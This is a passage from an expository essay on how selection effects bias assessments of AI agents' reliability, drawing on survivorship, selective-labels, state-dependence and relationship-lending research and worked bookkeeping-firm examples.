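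Dropping systems early can also make a system look worse than it is. A system dropped after failing its first task keeps an observed failure rate of 100%. Across all the better systems in the example, including the survivors, the observed failure rate averages about 3.4% instead of the true 1%. For the worse systems, it averages about 25% instead of 10%. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this happens quite generally when people try options again because they did well at first. A lucky early result leads to more trials, which pull the average back towards the true rate, while an unlucky one tends to remain uncorrected. A vendor's showcase may therefore make its best agent look too good, while the records of a firm that switches agents quickly make most agents look too bad.

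### Persistent differences and effects of experience

Economists faced the same problem when they studied work and unemployment. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) distinguishes two explanations. Under true state dependence, being unemployed changes something, so an otherwise identical person who had not been unemployed would behave differently later. Under spurious state dependence, people differ in lasting ways that the researcher hasn't measured, and past unemployment is only a sign of those differences.

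Heckman illustrates the possibilities with urns of red and black balls. Each person draws from an urn, and a red ball means the event happens. If the event is a failure, his four urn schemes correspond to different assumptions about AI systems.

- Everyone has an identical urn and puts each ball back after drawing it. All the systems are equally reliable, so a system's record is no help in predicting its next result.
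- The urns differ, but their contents never change. These are hidden types: the record helps the user estimate the failure rate, and has no effect on it.
- The urns start out identical, and each draw changes the contents. A developer who corrects an agent's instructions after every failure would create this kind of dependence.
- The urns start out identical, and someone regularly swaps some of the balls at random, whatever the outcomes. This resembles a service whose developer updates the model on a fixed schedule. Past results are still informative, but old ones less so than recent ones.

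The difference matters for policy. On one view Heckman describes, a spell of unemployment damages a person's later prospects, so short-term measures against unemployment have lasting benefits. On the other, it only reveals differences that already existed between people, so the benefits don't last. The firm should likewise be patient with a new agent if experience improves its agents, but try several and drop the bad ones early if they merely differ.

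Researchers can't distinguish the explanations using only counts of how many events each person had. Heckman recounts that early researchers of accident-prone workers tried to do this and failed, until Bates and Neyman showed in 1951 that individual histories are needed. Heckman suggests comparing people with themselves at different times, or giving each person a separate baseline in the statistical model. People who are prone to an event will have experienced it more often both in the past and in the present, so if researchers use a single baseline for everyone, past experience will seem to have an effect that it doesn't have.

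In his study of married women's employment, Heckman found that past work affected current work among women past their childbearing years, even after he allowed for persistent differences between the women. The effect was weak for younger women. Estimates that handle these differences badly "dramatically overstate" the effect. Experience can therefore have an effect even when persistent differences exist, so if a firm finds a composition effect among its agents, some of them may also have improved.

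Comparing a system with its own past can also mislead when users drop systems for failing. The 470 survivors in the example had no failures in their first 20 tasks but fail on 2.2% of tasks after that, so use would seem to make systems worse. If users had kept all 1,000 systems for 40 tasks, they would have seen a failure rate of about 5.5% in both the first 20 tasks and the last 20. The firm can get closer to this full record by continuing to test dropped systems on tasks where a failure does no harm. Economists have also developed ways to remove this kind of bias from credit data.

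### The causal diagram

Researchers often draw such problems as diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. For the reuse of AI systems, the main arrows are these:

- from the system's hidden type to its early results, and also to its later results
- from the difficulty of the work to both sets of results
- from the early results to the user's decision to keep the system
- from the user's tolerance of errors to the same decision
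- from repeated use to the later results, if use really changes the system

The last arrow represents any improvement that use causes in a system. Even if use doesn't improve systems, the ones users kept will do better later than the ones they dropped, because the hidden type affects both early and later results.

Several causes affect whether users keep a system, which makes that decision a collider in statistical terms. If an analyst looks only at the kept systems, these causes become associated even if they were unrelated at the start. Suppose users assign the 1,000 systems at random to ordinary work, with the failure rates above, or to easy work, where every failure rate is ten times lower. After 20 tasks, the better type makes up 87% of the kept systems on ordinary work but only about 55% on easy work. An analyst who sees only the kept systems might conclude that harder work made systems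 more reliable.

Comparisons of safeguards have the same problem. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) describes an imaginary medical trial of a treatment that halves every patient's risk of death. Half the patients have an unknown genetic factor that makes their risk five times as high. The treatment keeps more of these high-risk patients alive, so after some time they make up 27% of the survivors in the treated group and 12% in the control group. The treatment then appears less effective, although it still halves each patient's risk.

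Now suppose a safeguard halves the failure rate of each of the 1,000 systems, so that the average before any use is 2.75% instead of 5.5%. After 20 tasks, the survivors fail on about 1.8% of tasks with the safeguard and 2.2% without it. A firm that compared only survivors would conclude that the safeguard prevents less than a fifth of failures, when it prevents half. Bartlett and his co-authors suggest measures such as the proportion of the original group that survives to a given date. Here, about 63% of the systems with the safeguard complete 20 tasks without a failure, compared with 47% of those without it. The researchers also note that their example is deliberately extreme, and that the distortion is smaller when events are rare or the hidden differences are modest.

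### Selection of tasks

A user can keep the same system and change what it does. Suppose an agent fails on 20% of hard tasks and 0.5% of easy ones. At first, 10% of its tasks are hard, so its overall failure rate is

0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 2.45%

After a few bad experiences, the user does most of the hard tasks without the agent, and they fall to 2% of its load. The rate becomes

0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.89%

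The agent's failure rate has fallen by almost two-thirds, although it is no better at either kind of task. The user has learned something useful, and the lower rate is a correct forecast as long as the new mix of uses continues. But employees now have to do the hard tasks, and the agent's record doesn't show how well they do them, so it can't show whether the firm as a whole makes fewer mistakes.

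Growing trust can have the opposite effect and raise the overall failure rate. Suppose a new version halves both failure rates, to 10% on hard tasks and 0.25% on easy ones, and the user responds by raising the share of hard tasks to 30%. The overall rate rises from 2.45% to about 3.2%, even though the new version is more reliable on both kinds of task. To compare the versions fairly, the user can apply both sets of failure rates to the same mix. With hard tasks at 10%, the new version would fail on about 1.2% of tasks. Analysts of driverless cars make a similar adjustment for the types of road driven. The adjustment works only if the categories capture what makes a task hard. If "hard" covers both long contracts and contracts in a foreign language, and the user withdraws only the foreign-language ones, on which the system fails more often, the failure rate on hard tasks will fall even though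 the system has not improved.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

When a user withholds tasks from an agent, the record contains no results for those tasks. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) named the general problem, where a "label" is the outcome a researcher would use to check a prediction. In the paper's bail example, if a judge doesn't release a defendant, the court never learns whether the defendant would have failed to return, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample.

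D'Amour (2025) describes this problem in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, drawing on his experience advising a company that made very small loans. Loan officers decided on the applications, and the company was exploring whether machine learning could help it make better decisions and more of them. If an officer had approved a loan that the system would have refused, the repayment data showed which decision was right. If the officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no repayment data to check. The system's performance could therefore lie anywhere in a range whose width depended on the number of such refusals.

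The bookkeeping firm can calculate a range in the same way. Suppose an employee looks at 1,000 tasks, gives 900 to the agent, and keeps the 100 that seem risky. The agent fails on five. If it had done all 1,000, it could have failed on anywhere from none to all of the 100 withheld tasks, so its failure rate would have been between 0.5% and 10.5%. More successes on tasks the employee considers safe won't narrow the range much.

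If the firm knows everything that influenced the employee's choice, it can do better by comparing withheld tasks with similar ones that the agent did. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, describe methods that rely on this assumption. They also criticise the common practice of building and testing a model on the selected cases as if they were representative. But an employee may have withheld a contract because a supplier sounded evasive on the phone, and that won't be in the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range of possible answers when the person deciding has information missing from the data, unless the analyst makes further assumptions.

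Lakkaraju and co-authors use differences in how lenient decision-makers are. Suppose the firm distributes tasks among its employees at random, and one of them gives the agent 98% of hers. Her record includes most of the kinds of tasks that more cautious colleagues withhold. It leaves only two percentage points of uncertainty instead of ten. The firm could also choose a few withheld tasks at random, let the agent attempt them, and check the results before acting on them.

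Medical researchers have long called a similar problem verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Doctors may order the definitive test for a disease only for patients who already seem ill, which distorts estimates of a cheaper test's accuracy. An employee who checks only the invoices that look odd creates the same bias, because the failures found this way show little about errors in invoices that look fine. If the employee also checks 100 random invoices that look fine and finds no errors, the firm can put an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate among such invoices.

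Sometimes the system determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies models that accept applicants who score above a threshold, where outcomes become known only for those accepted. Similarly, an agent that passes a task to a person whenever its confidence score is below a threshold has a record only of the tasks it kept. If the developer lowers that threshold, the agent will start doing kinds of tasks that its record doesn't cover, even if nothing else about it changes.

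### Selection of users

The people who use a system also change over time, because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 1,000 users start with the same version. It fails on 1% of tasks for 700 of them and on 10% for the other 300, whose work suits it less well. The average failure rate across users is 3.7%. If a tenth of the first group and 70% of the second stop using it within a year, 720 users remain, and their average failure rate is about 2.1%. A vendor could truthfully report that its experienced users see a much lower failure rate than its new ones, even if no user had become more skilful. The same effect could skew data that group users of coding agents by experience.

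Failures can also become harder to see when users leave. Suppose an agent fails on 2% of tasks, half of its users notice and report 80% of failures, and the other half notice and report 20%. The reported failure rate is then 1%. The users who notice more failures are likely to be less happy with the agent. If three-quarters of them leave and everyone else stays, the reported rate falls to 0.64%, while the true rate is still 2%.

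Vendors also select customers. In *Beyond LLM Wrappers*, Kumar GS and Tanniru (2026) describe a financial AI product made by their employer, Finteract AI. They report on 15 deployments over about 11 months, chosen from more than 150 clients partly because the clients chosen had well-organised data. In a sample of about 500 recommendations from early pilots, 7–9% contained a claim that the source records didn't support, compared with fewer than 1% in an equivalent sample from the later system. The average setup time for a new customer fell from about six weeks to two.

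Part of the improvement may well be real, since the later system checked claims against the records before showing them to users. But Kumar GS and Tanniru acknowledge that customers with good data are probably over-represented. They also say that customer selection may have affected the reduction in errors, and that "possibly easier customer selection" contributed to the faster set-up. A prospective client with duplicate vendors and missing tax codes should therefore expect worse results than these 15 customers had. To estimate how much worse, it would need results from clients with similar data, including any who tried the product and gave up.

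## How lending research separates learning from selection

Long-standing borrowers often pay lower interest rates than new ones. This may be because banks have learned which borrowers are safe, or because the risky borrowers dropped out early. Economists have spent decades trying to tell these explanations apart, and one of their methods could also show whether people learn from using AI systems.

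### What the current bank knows

A bank that has made several loans to a firm knows things about it that other banks don't, and can profit from this. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers have a 1% chance of default and half have a 9% chance, and other banks can't tell which are which. At the costs in the earlier pricing example, the bank breaks even with a margin of about 0.55 percentage points on the safer borrowers and 5.3 points on the riskier ones. A bank that couldn't tell them apart would need a margin of about 2.8 points on every loan to break even.

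Suppose a rival offers all of these borrowers a margin of 2.8 points, a price set for a 5% default rate. The current bank can undercut that offer for the safer borrowers and let the riskier ones go, leaving the rival with borrowers who default 9% of the time. A rival that foresees this won't offer anyone less than about 5.3 points. The current bank can therefore charge its safer borrowers almost that much, nearly ten times the margin at which it breaks even on them.

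Economists call this hold-up. Sharpe (1989) modeled its effect on new borrowers in *Asymmetric information, bank lending, and implicit contracts*. Banks expect to profit from a customer later, so they compete by lending to new firms at rates that lose money at first. Too much credit then goes to inexperienced and lower-quality firms, unless banks can commit in advance to fair terms (a reputation for keeping promises can be enough). Rajan (1992) described a related problem in *Insiders and Outsiders*. A well-informed bank can step in before a firm's project goes wrong, but it also gains bargaining power over the firm's profits, and firms choose their lenders partly to limit that power.

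In Sharpe's model, rates rise over a relationship because the bank has learned something that its rivals haven't. *Lines of Credit and Relationship Lending in Small Firm Finance* (Berger and Udell, 1994) describes two models in which rates fall. In Petersen and Rajan's, banks charge less once they have found out which borrowers are safe. In Boot and Thakor's, borrowers pay less and stop pledging collateral after a successful project, although the model involves no learning. Since rates can rise or fall when banks learn, and can also fall when they don't, the trend in rates can't settle whether banks learn.

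### Early correlations

In *The Benefits of Lending Relationships*, Petersen and Rajan (1994) used a US government survey of small firms and found that close ties with a lender mainly made credit easier to get and had a smaller effect on its price. Firms that borrowed from several lenders paid more and could borrow less.

Berger and Udell used the same survey of about 3,400 businesses, conducted by telephone in 1988 and 1989. Petersen and Rajan had found no link between the length of a relationship and the loan rate. Berger and Udell thought this was because their data included mortgages, car loans and equipment loans, for which a bank's knowledge of the customer matters less. Among the 872 firms that had a line of credit (a standing permission to borrow up to a limit), those with longer relationships tended to pay lower rates and were less likely to pledge collateral. Berger and Udell also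 separated a firm's age, which affects its reputation with every lender, from the number of years it had borrowed from its current lender.

Berger and Udell (1995) reported the same pattern in *Relationship Lending and Lines of Credit in Small Firm Finance*. According to Botsch and Vanasco, the discount for a ten-year relationship was 0.48 percentage points, which would save a firm $480 a year on a $100,000 loan.

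However, these firms were not randomly assigned to long or short relationships. A composition effect could produce the discount if weak firms failed or lost their loans early, or hide part of it if strong firms left for better offers. Researchers can control for information in a firm's accounts, but a bank manager may have turned a firm away for reasons the accounts don't show.

Researchers can control for hidden differences between firms by comparing banks that lend to the same firm. Fernando, Chakraborty and Mallick (2002), in *The Importance of Being Known*, compared the credit limits that different banks gave a single firm, so the firm's quality couldn't account for the difference. This comparison still doesn't rule out selection by the firm, which may stay longest with whichever bank was generous from the start.

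### A measure of quality that lenders never saw

Botsch and Vanasco took their solution from labour economics. In *Learning and Wage Dynamics*, Farber and Gibbons (1996) used workers' scores on a US armed forces aptitude test, which employers didn't see. Botsch and Vanasco recount that these scores predicted wages better the longer someone had been working, apparently because employers were learning about the ability the test measured. The method needs a measure of quality that the researcher has but the decision-maker lacked. If decisions come to agree with that measure over time, the decision-maker must be learning from some other source.

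Botsch and Vanasco applied this to syndicated loans, in which a group of lenders makes a loan to one borrower and a lead bank negotiates the terms. Their data cover 12,220 loans to 2,699 publicly traded firms between 1986 and 2003. To be sure that no lender could have seen their measures of quality, they took them from the future:

- **Share prices in the 2008 crisis.** They measured how each firm's shares performed from mid-August to mid-November 2008, around the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, and subtracted the return that general market movements would explain. The average firm lost 9.8%.
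- **Worst later credit rating.** They recorded the lowest rating that the agency Standard & Poor's gave each firm between 2004 and 2010, on a scale from 1 (default on some debts) to 28 (AAA).

A firm that came through the crisis well probably had strengths that a lender in the 1990s could have begun to notice. The two measures have a correlation of only 0.28, so each is a partly separate test.

When lenders made a firm's first loan, they already knew things the researchers didn't, perhaps from meeting the managers or reading private documents. Firms that paid one percentage point more on their first loan did about 1.8 points worse on the share-price measure years later, even after allowing for the state of their accounts. If Botsch and Vanasco had used the raw measures, they could have mistaken this initial knowledge for learning. So they predicted each measure from the terms of the firm's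 first loan and its finances at that time, and kept only the part they couldn't predict. By construction, this remainder is unrelated to the price of the first loan.

Suppose two firms received identical terms on their first loans, and in 2008 the shares of one lost 10% while those of the other lost 46%. If lenders had been learning, the stronger firm should already have been paying less by its fourth loan in, say, 1999. Botsch and Vanasco tested for this with a pricing equation, which in simplified form is

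margin = other factors + φ × (previous loans) + δ₀ × (hidden measure) + δ × (hidden measure × previous loans)

The other factors include the firm's size, two standard estimates of its default risk, the collateral, the year and the industry. φ is the change in the margin with each additional loan for a firm whose hidden measure is average. δ is the extra change for a firm with a better measure. If lenders learn, δ should be negative, because stronger firms would pay progressively less than weaker ones.

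### How far apart the borrowers moved

With the share-price measure, Botsch and Vanasco estimated δ at −5.3 basis points, with a standard error of 2.2. One standard deviation in share performance was about 36 percentage points, the same as the difference between the two firms above. The stronger firm therefore gained

5.3 × 0.36 = 1.9 basis points

on the weaker one with each new loan, or about 5.7 by the fourth. The ratings measure gave an estimate of −0.25 per step on the rating scale, with a standard error of 0.09. A standard deviation there is about 4.8 steps, so the same calculation gives 1.2 basis points per loan.

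On an average loan of $336 million, 1.9 basis points are worth about $64,000 a year. But the average margin was 158 basis points, and adding the share-price measure raised the share of variation in margins that the equation explained only from 55.1% to 55.3%. Botsch and Vanasco regard the gap as a lower limit on how much lenders learned, since a bank can keep some of the benefit instead of passing it on in the price. The hidden measures are also noisy signs of what a lender might have noticed a decade earlier. The results are good evidence that lenders learned something, but they can't show how much.

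The gains went mostly to the best borrowers. Botsch and Vanasco estimated separate effects for firms above and below average, and found that an average firm's margin rose by about 1.3 basis points with each loan. Their estimates imply that the margin fell by about 1.6 basis points per loan for a firm one standard deviation better on the share-price measure and rose by about 2.4 for a firm one standard deviation worse, though the evidence that weak firms fared worse than average ones is thin. Lenders also gave better firms larger credit lines, but not larger fixed-term loans. These results partly support Sharpe, since most borrowers paid more as the relationship went on, even while lenders were learning about them.

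The result for changes of chief executive is more tentative. Botsch and Vanasco compared loans according to whether the firm had the same chief executive in the year of the loan as in 2008. δ was −7.3 when the chief executive was the same and about −2.7, not significantly different from zero, otherwise. The difference between the two estimates was significant only at the 10% level. They infer that much of what lenders had learned was about the chief executive. They didn't observe lenders reassessing a firm after it appointed a new chief executive, which would be closer to what an AI user should do after a version change. Firms that had moved to another industry showed a similar pattern, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

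### Whether uneven exit could produce the same gap

Botsch and Vanasco counted a firm's earlier loans from the whole syndicated market, including those from other banks. For example, they recorded IBM's syndicated loan of October 1998 as its seventh dealing because it had six earlier ones with other lenders, even though the lead bank had never lent to it in a syndicate before. They did this because members of a syndicate probably share information, and outsiders can infer some of it from the terms of past loans. Their main result therefore concerns what lenders learned as a group, whereas Sharpe's theory requires the current bank to know more than its rivals. They report that their results also held when they counted only dealings with a particular lead bank. This makes some private learning plausible, although that bank may also have read the public record. Similarly, someone who relies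 more on an AI system after a year may have learned from its results or from other people's reviews.

The hidden measures also exist only for firms that lasted long enough to have traded shares in 2008 or a credit rating at some point between 2004 and 2010. These firms were safer than the wider group of public borrowers, with an average estimated default risk of 7.8% compared with 10.5%, and they paid lower margins. The data therefore show little about what lenders learned from borrowers that failed before then, which are the ones a lender would most want to recognise.

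Uneven exit could also widen the gap between the average margins of strong and weak firms, even if lenders learn nothing. Suppose 100 strong and 100 weak firms take out a first loan, and half of each group pays a margin of 100 basis points while the other half pays 200. Lenders never change a firm's margin. But strong firms can often raise money by selling bonds instead, so before each new loan, 60% of the strong firms on the higher margin leave the loan market, while all other firms stay.

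| Loan | Strong firms left | Their average margin | Weak firms left | Their average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| Second | 70 | 129 | 100 | 150 |
| Third | 58 | 114 | 100 | 150 |

A researcher would see strong firms paying less and less for loans, just as if lenders were learning which firms were strong. Comparing firms with the same number of past loans doesn't solve this problem, because strong firms that take a third loan didn't pay the same for their first as strong firms typically do.

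Comparing each firm with itself solves this problem, because no firm's margin changed in the example. Botsch and Vanasco made this comparison by giving every borrower its own baseline, one of the remedies Heckman had suggested for employment data. The estimate of δ grew in magnitude from −5.3 to −6.1 with the share-price measure and more than doubled with the ratings measure. So this simple kind of exit can't have produced their gap.

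A more complicated kind of exit might have contributed. Suppose lenders' offers go up or down at random, and strong firms leave the market whenever an offer would raise their margin. The data contain only accepted offers, so each strong firm's margin would appear to fall over time, even compared with its own baseline. This is less of a concern than in data from one bank, because firms that move to another syndicated lender stay in the sample and only those that stop using syndicated loans altogether drop out. Exit could also have made the gap smaller, if the weak firms with the fastest-rising margins didn't survive until 2008.

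Botsch and Vanasco tested several other explanations as well:

- Strong firms might choose lenders that reward loyalty with bigger discounts. With a separate baseline for each lender, the estimate for the share-price measure was still −4.4.
- Some firms and banks might suit each other unusually well. A separate baseline for every pair of firm and bank gave −6.3.
- Public news about a firm might have become a better guide to its fate as 2008 approached. When they let the effect of the hidden measure vary with the calendar year as well as with the number of loans, the estimate barely changed, and they found no trend by year.
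- Cheap loans might have helped firms through the crisis, so that low margins caused good outcomes. They removed from the measures whatever they could predict from a firm's access to syndicated credit in 2006–09 and from its total number of loans up to 2003.

They also tested past measures that lenders would already have known when making the first loan. The predictive power of these measures didn't grow with further loans, as expected if the method properly removed what lenders knew at the start.

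### Borrowers who change banks

If banks can overcharge their good borrowers, some of those borrowers should gain by switching. Ioannidou and Ongena (2010), as summarised by Botsch and Vanasco, studied this by matching comparable loans in Bolivia's credit register. Firms that switched banks got a discount, but their rates then rose with each renewal at the new bank. This roughly fits hold-up theory, in which a bank attracts a customer with a cheap loan, then charges more once it knows more about the customer than its rivals do. Botsch and Vanasco suggest that averages like these hide differences between borrowers, because in their own data the best firms' rates fell.

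Borrowers who switch banks are a selected group. A bank can match a rival's offer to keep a borrower it wants, so those who leave may include many whom their bank was willing to lose. Some researchers therefore study relationships that ended for reasons unrelated to the borrower, such as trouble at the bank. Botsch and Vanasco cite Slovin and colleagues (1993) and Darmouni (2016) as examples.

The earlier figures show why the reason for leaving matters. When a healthy bank lets borrowers go, a new lender should suspect that they are the riskier type and ask for a margin of 5.3 percentage points. If the old bank has collapsed and released all its borrowers, half of them are still the safer type, and a new lender can break even at 2.8 points. A bank that knew the safer borrowers needed a margin of only 0.55 points on them, and the increase to 2.8 is due to the loss of that knowledge. A study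 of ordinary departures would mix the effect of this loss with the effect of lenders suspecting that borrowers who leave are riskier.

AI users also have to stop using systems for reasons unrelated to performance. A developer may retire a version on a fixed date, or a firm may lose access because a supplier stops serving its country. A cancelled contract is weaker evidence against an agent if every customer lost the service on the same day.

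Degryse, Kokas and Minetti (2021) used mergers in a similar way in *Banking on Experience*. When one bank takes over another, it acquires the other bank's history with borrowers without having built those relationships itself. Experience can make it cheaper for a lead bank to monitor a borrower, but it can also make the bank "lazy". To see which effect dominates, they looked at the share that the lead bank keeps in 20,932 syndicated loans, because other lenders will want it to keep more if they expect it to neglect monitoring.

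In their model, monitoring at level m gives a probability m that the borrower repays, and costs the lead bank cm²/2. If the borrower repays, the loan returns R per unit lent. If the borrower defaults, the lead bank can still get V, for example by reselling the borrower's assets to other firms in the industry. To make the lead bank choose a given level of monitoring, the others must require it to keep a share of

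(m × c + V) / R

Suppose the others want a 95% chance of repayment and R is 1/0.95, so that they just break even. With c at 0.2 and V at 0.1, the lead bank must keep about 28% of the loan. If experience halves the cost of monitoring, the bank needs to keep only about 19%. If experience instead doubles what the bank can recover after a default, the bank has less reason to prevent one and must keep about 37%.

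Degryse and colleagues found that lead banks kept smaller shares when they had more experience with the borrower or the other lenders, and larger shares when they had more experience of the industry. The results held when the researchers used mergers as an outside source of experience. However, banks choose their merger partners, and a merger can change a bank's size and the competition it faces as well as its knowledge. The bookkeeping firm faces a similar trade-off, since its employee may have become quicker at spotting a bad invoice but also less inclined to look.

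### A hidden-score test for AI

The Farber and Gibbons method could show whether people learn from using AI systems. An auditor would test the systems on a large set of tasks like the users' own and keep the scores secret. Researchers would then record how much each user relied on a system, such as the share of its results the user accepted without checking. If users are learning, the secret score should predict their reliance better the longer they use the system.

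Half of the 1,000 unchanging systems from the previous section fail on 1% of tasks, and the other half fail on 10%. The auditor knows which type each system is. If users kept every system, noticed every failure and updated by Bayes' theorem, their average estimates of the failure rate would change as follows.

| Tasks completed | Estimate for better systems | Estimate for worse systems |
|---|---|---|
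| 0 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| 50 | 1.7% | 9.3% |

The average across all 1,000 systems stays at 5.5% throughout, so a survey of users' average trust would show no change even while users were learning a lot. The learning shows up only when the researchers split the systems by hidden score.

Users may know something at the start, perhaps from reviews, so the researchers should first remove from the audit score whatever a user's initial decisions about checking already reflected. They can then estimate

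reliance = other factors + φ × (tasks so far) + δ₀ × (remaining score) + δ × (remaining score × tasks so far)

A positive δ would mean that users came to rely more on the more reliable systems. If φ were positive and δ were zero, users would be relying more on good and bad systems alike over time, which would suggest habit or a heavier workload rather than learning. The vendor's published benchmark results could serve as a check, because users had them from the beginning. After the researchers remove the part of those results reflected in users' first decisions, the remainder shouldn't become a better predictor of reliance with use.

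Most firms use only a few systems, so the auditor could instead score a single version separately on many kinds of task, such as invoices, contract amendments and tax forms. The auditor would then test whether a user gradually hands over more of the work the system does well and checks more of the work it does badly. For each new version, the auditor has to score the system again and restart the count of tasks, at least as a separate variable.

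The result would be weaker if users missed some failures. If they noticed only one failure in five, and correctly allowed for this, their estimates for the two types would differ by about 3 percentage points after 50 tasks, instead of about 7.5. Users who noticed every failure would reach roughly the same 3-point gap after ten tasks.

A positive δ also wouldn't show that users trust a system the right amount. Suppose the better systems fail 1% of the time and the worse ones 10%. Users who estimated these rates at 0.1% and 1% would have learned to tell the systems apart while underestimating both rates tenfold. To find such errors, the researchers would have to compare reliance with the audited failure rates themselves.

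### Keeping some dropped systems at random

The hidden-score test can fail completely if users drop systems. Suppose they drop each system at its first failure, as in the original example. The 470 systems that remain after 20 tasks all have clean records, so users estimate a 2.2% failure rate for each, whatever its audit score. Users trust these systems more than they did at first, but that trust is unrelated to the hidden score. A researcher who looked only at the remaining systems would conclude that users had learned nothing, even though they had removed 439 of the 500 worse systems by dropping those that failed.

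A partial solution is to treat dropping a system as a decision to reduce reliance on it to zero, and to keep the system in the data. The data then show that users reacted to failures, but not how the dropped systems would have performed. Some may have been good but had one unlucky result, and others might have improved.

Researchers could find out by randomly keeping some of the systems that users decide to drop. A lottery would give each one a one-in-ten chance of staying in use on work where a failure does no harm, such as old invoices that the firm already knows how to treat correctly. The user would still review the system's results and state how much checking they would want if the work were real. In the example, users would drop about 530 systems in the first 20 tasks, and the lottery would keep about 53 of them, roughly 9 of the better type and 44 of the worse.

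The researchers count each retained system ten times, once for itself and nine times for the similar systems that lost the lottery. The 470 survivors and the 53 retained systems then represent the original 1,000, and their weighted failure rate returns to 5.5%. The researchers can repeat the hidden-score test on this weighted group without the bias from dropping systems, and can check whether the original group's failure rate falls with use.

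The lottery has to be random because if users chose which dropped systems to keep, they would probably keep those whose failures seemed excusable, and these might be better than the rest.

If each of the 53 retained systems did another 20 tasks, the researchers could expect about 90 failures in 1,060 tasks, or about 8.5%, with a margin of error of roughly two percentage points. That would be precise enough to distinguish the dropped systems from the survivors. A bank that ran the same lottery would have to lend money to borrowers it expected to default. An AI user can run it on old work, paying for the computing and an employee's time to compare the answers.

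## What people learn from using an AI system repeatedly

The users in the example of 1,000 systems could tell the good ones from the bad because they noticed every failure. In practice, a user learns from a task only after finding out whether the result was right, and for many tasks the user never finds out.

### When a user can judge the result

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge search goods, such as chairs, before paying for them. They can judge experience goods, such as restaurant meals, only after trying them. They may be unable to judge credence goods, such as car repairs that may have been unnecessary, even afterwards. In the classic definition by Darby and Karni (1973), the seller of a credence good is an expert who knows its quality. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, leave open what an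 algorithm's developer knows and consider only what its users can tell about its quality.

The same AI system can belong to any of these categories, depending on the task and the user. Someone who asks for a logo can look at it before using it. A programmer who asks for a sorting function can run it to see whether it works. Someone who asks for a letter in a language they can't read may never know how good it was. Many tasks fall into more than one category. A program can pass all its tests and still have a security hole that nobody finds. The bookkeeping firm will hear from a supplier whose invoice the agent failed to pay, but probably not from one whose discount it overlooked.

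Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models as agents, suggests that trust could grow more slowly in law, medicine or finance than in programming. Programmers can test and compare an agent's work fairly easily, while checking it in those other fields may take a lot of effort.

### Failures that nobody notices

If users miss some failures, the record looks better than the system:

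recorded failure rate = true failure rate × share of failures noticed

If an agent fails on 4% of tasks and an employee notices a quarter of the failures, the firm records a failure rate of about 1%. Further use makes the firm more confident in this figure but doesn't make the figure more accurate. After 1,000 tasks, a standard 95% range around the recorded rate would run from about 0.4% to 1.6%. After 10,000 tasks, it would run from 0.8% to 1.2%, but the true rate would still be 4%.

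Missed failures can also make the worse of two systems look better. For example, one agent might fail on 4% of tasks, but with errors that look plausible, so users notice only 10% of them. Another might fail on 1%, usually by crashing, so users notice 80% of its failures. The recorded failure rates would be 0.4% and 0.8%, and users would prefer the first agent even though it fails four times as often.

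To correct for this, the firm needs to know what share of the agent's failures its employee catches. It could plant 40 wrong results among the agent's output and count how many the employee finds. If the employee finds ten, the 480 clean invoices support an upper bound of about 2.5% on the failure rate instead of 0.6%. The planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as the agent's own, or the correction will be wrong too.

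### Learning about a pool of systems

Erlei and colleagues tested whether people learn when they do see every outcome. They recruited 330 people online to make 30 decisions each, ten on each of three questions: whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and learned the result immediately.

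Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, depending on the group, and participants were not told how many. Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the poor ones. A final group of 30 people, for whom nine of the ten systems were poor, saw both the accuracy label and a rating of each system's training data. Together, these identified the good system with certainty.

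Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected participants to be right about 55% of the time on their own. The study's design determined the chances of getting a correct answer by delegating. The last column combines the groups with no label and those with the accuracy label.

| Poor systems in ten | Correct if chosen at random | Correct if chosen by accuracy label | Decisions delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
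| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

A participant of average ability should have delegated every decision when three systems were poor and none when nine were. People adjusted in the right direction, but far too little. Experience helped slightly. Among those who saw no labels, the fitted trend implies that someone who began by delegating half of their decisions would delegate about 67% by the last round with three poor systems and 39% with nine. Erlei and colleagues consider these effects small, and in the group with three poor systems the learning soon stalled. When asked, participants overestimated the number of poor systems in the best pool and underestimated it in the other two, and their estimates didn't significantly improve over time.

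The accuracy label had no significant effect on how often people delegated, but it helped them choose better systems. It added about 1.2 correct answers per ten decisions when three systems were poor, and 0.8 when six were. With nine poor systems the gain was small and not statistically significant.

The group that could always identify a good system still delegated only 57.7% of its decisions, which cost its members an average of 147 of the 810 coins they could have expected from delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or distrusted AI despite the ratings. Risk aversion, which they also mention, is a poor explanation because every correct answer paid the same, so a cautious person should also have preferred a 90% chance of winning to a 55% chance. Participants' stated willingness to take risks also didn't predict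 how much they delegated.

Professionals may have another reason to avoid a good system. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024) points out that an expert who relies on an algorithm loses a chance to show competence and may appear less competent. Low use is therefore weak evidence that users have found a system unreliable.

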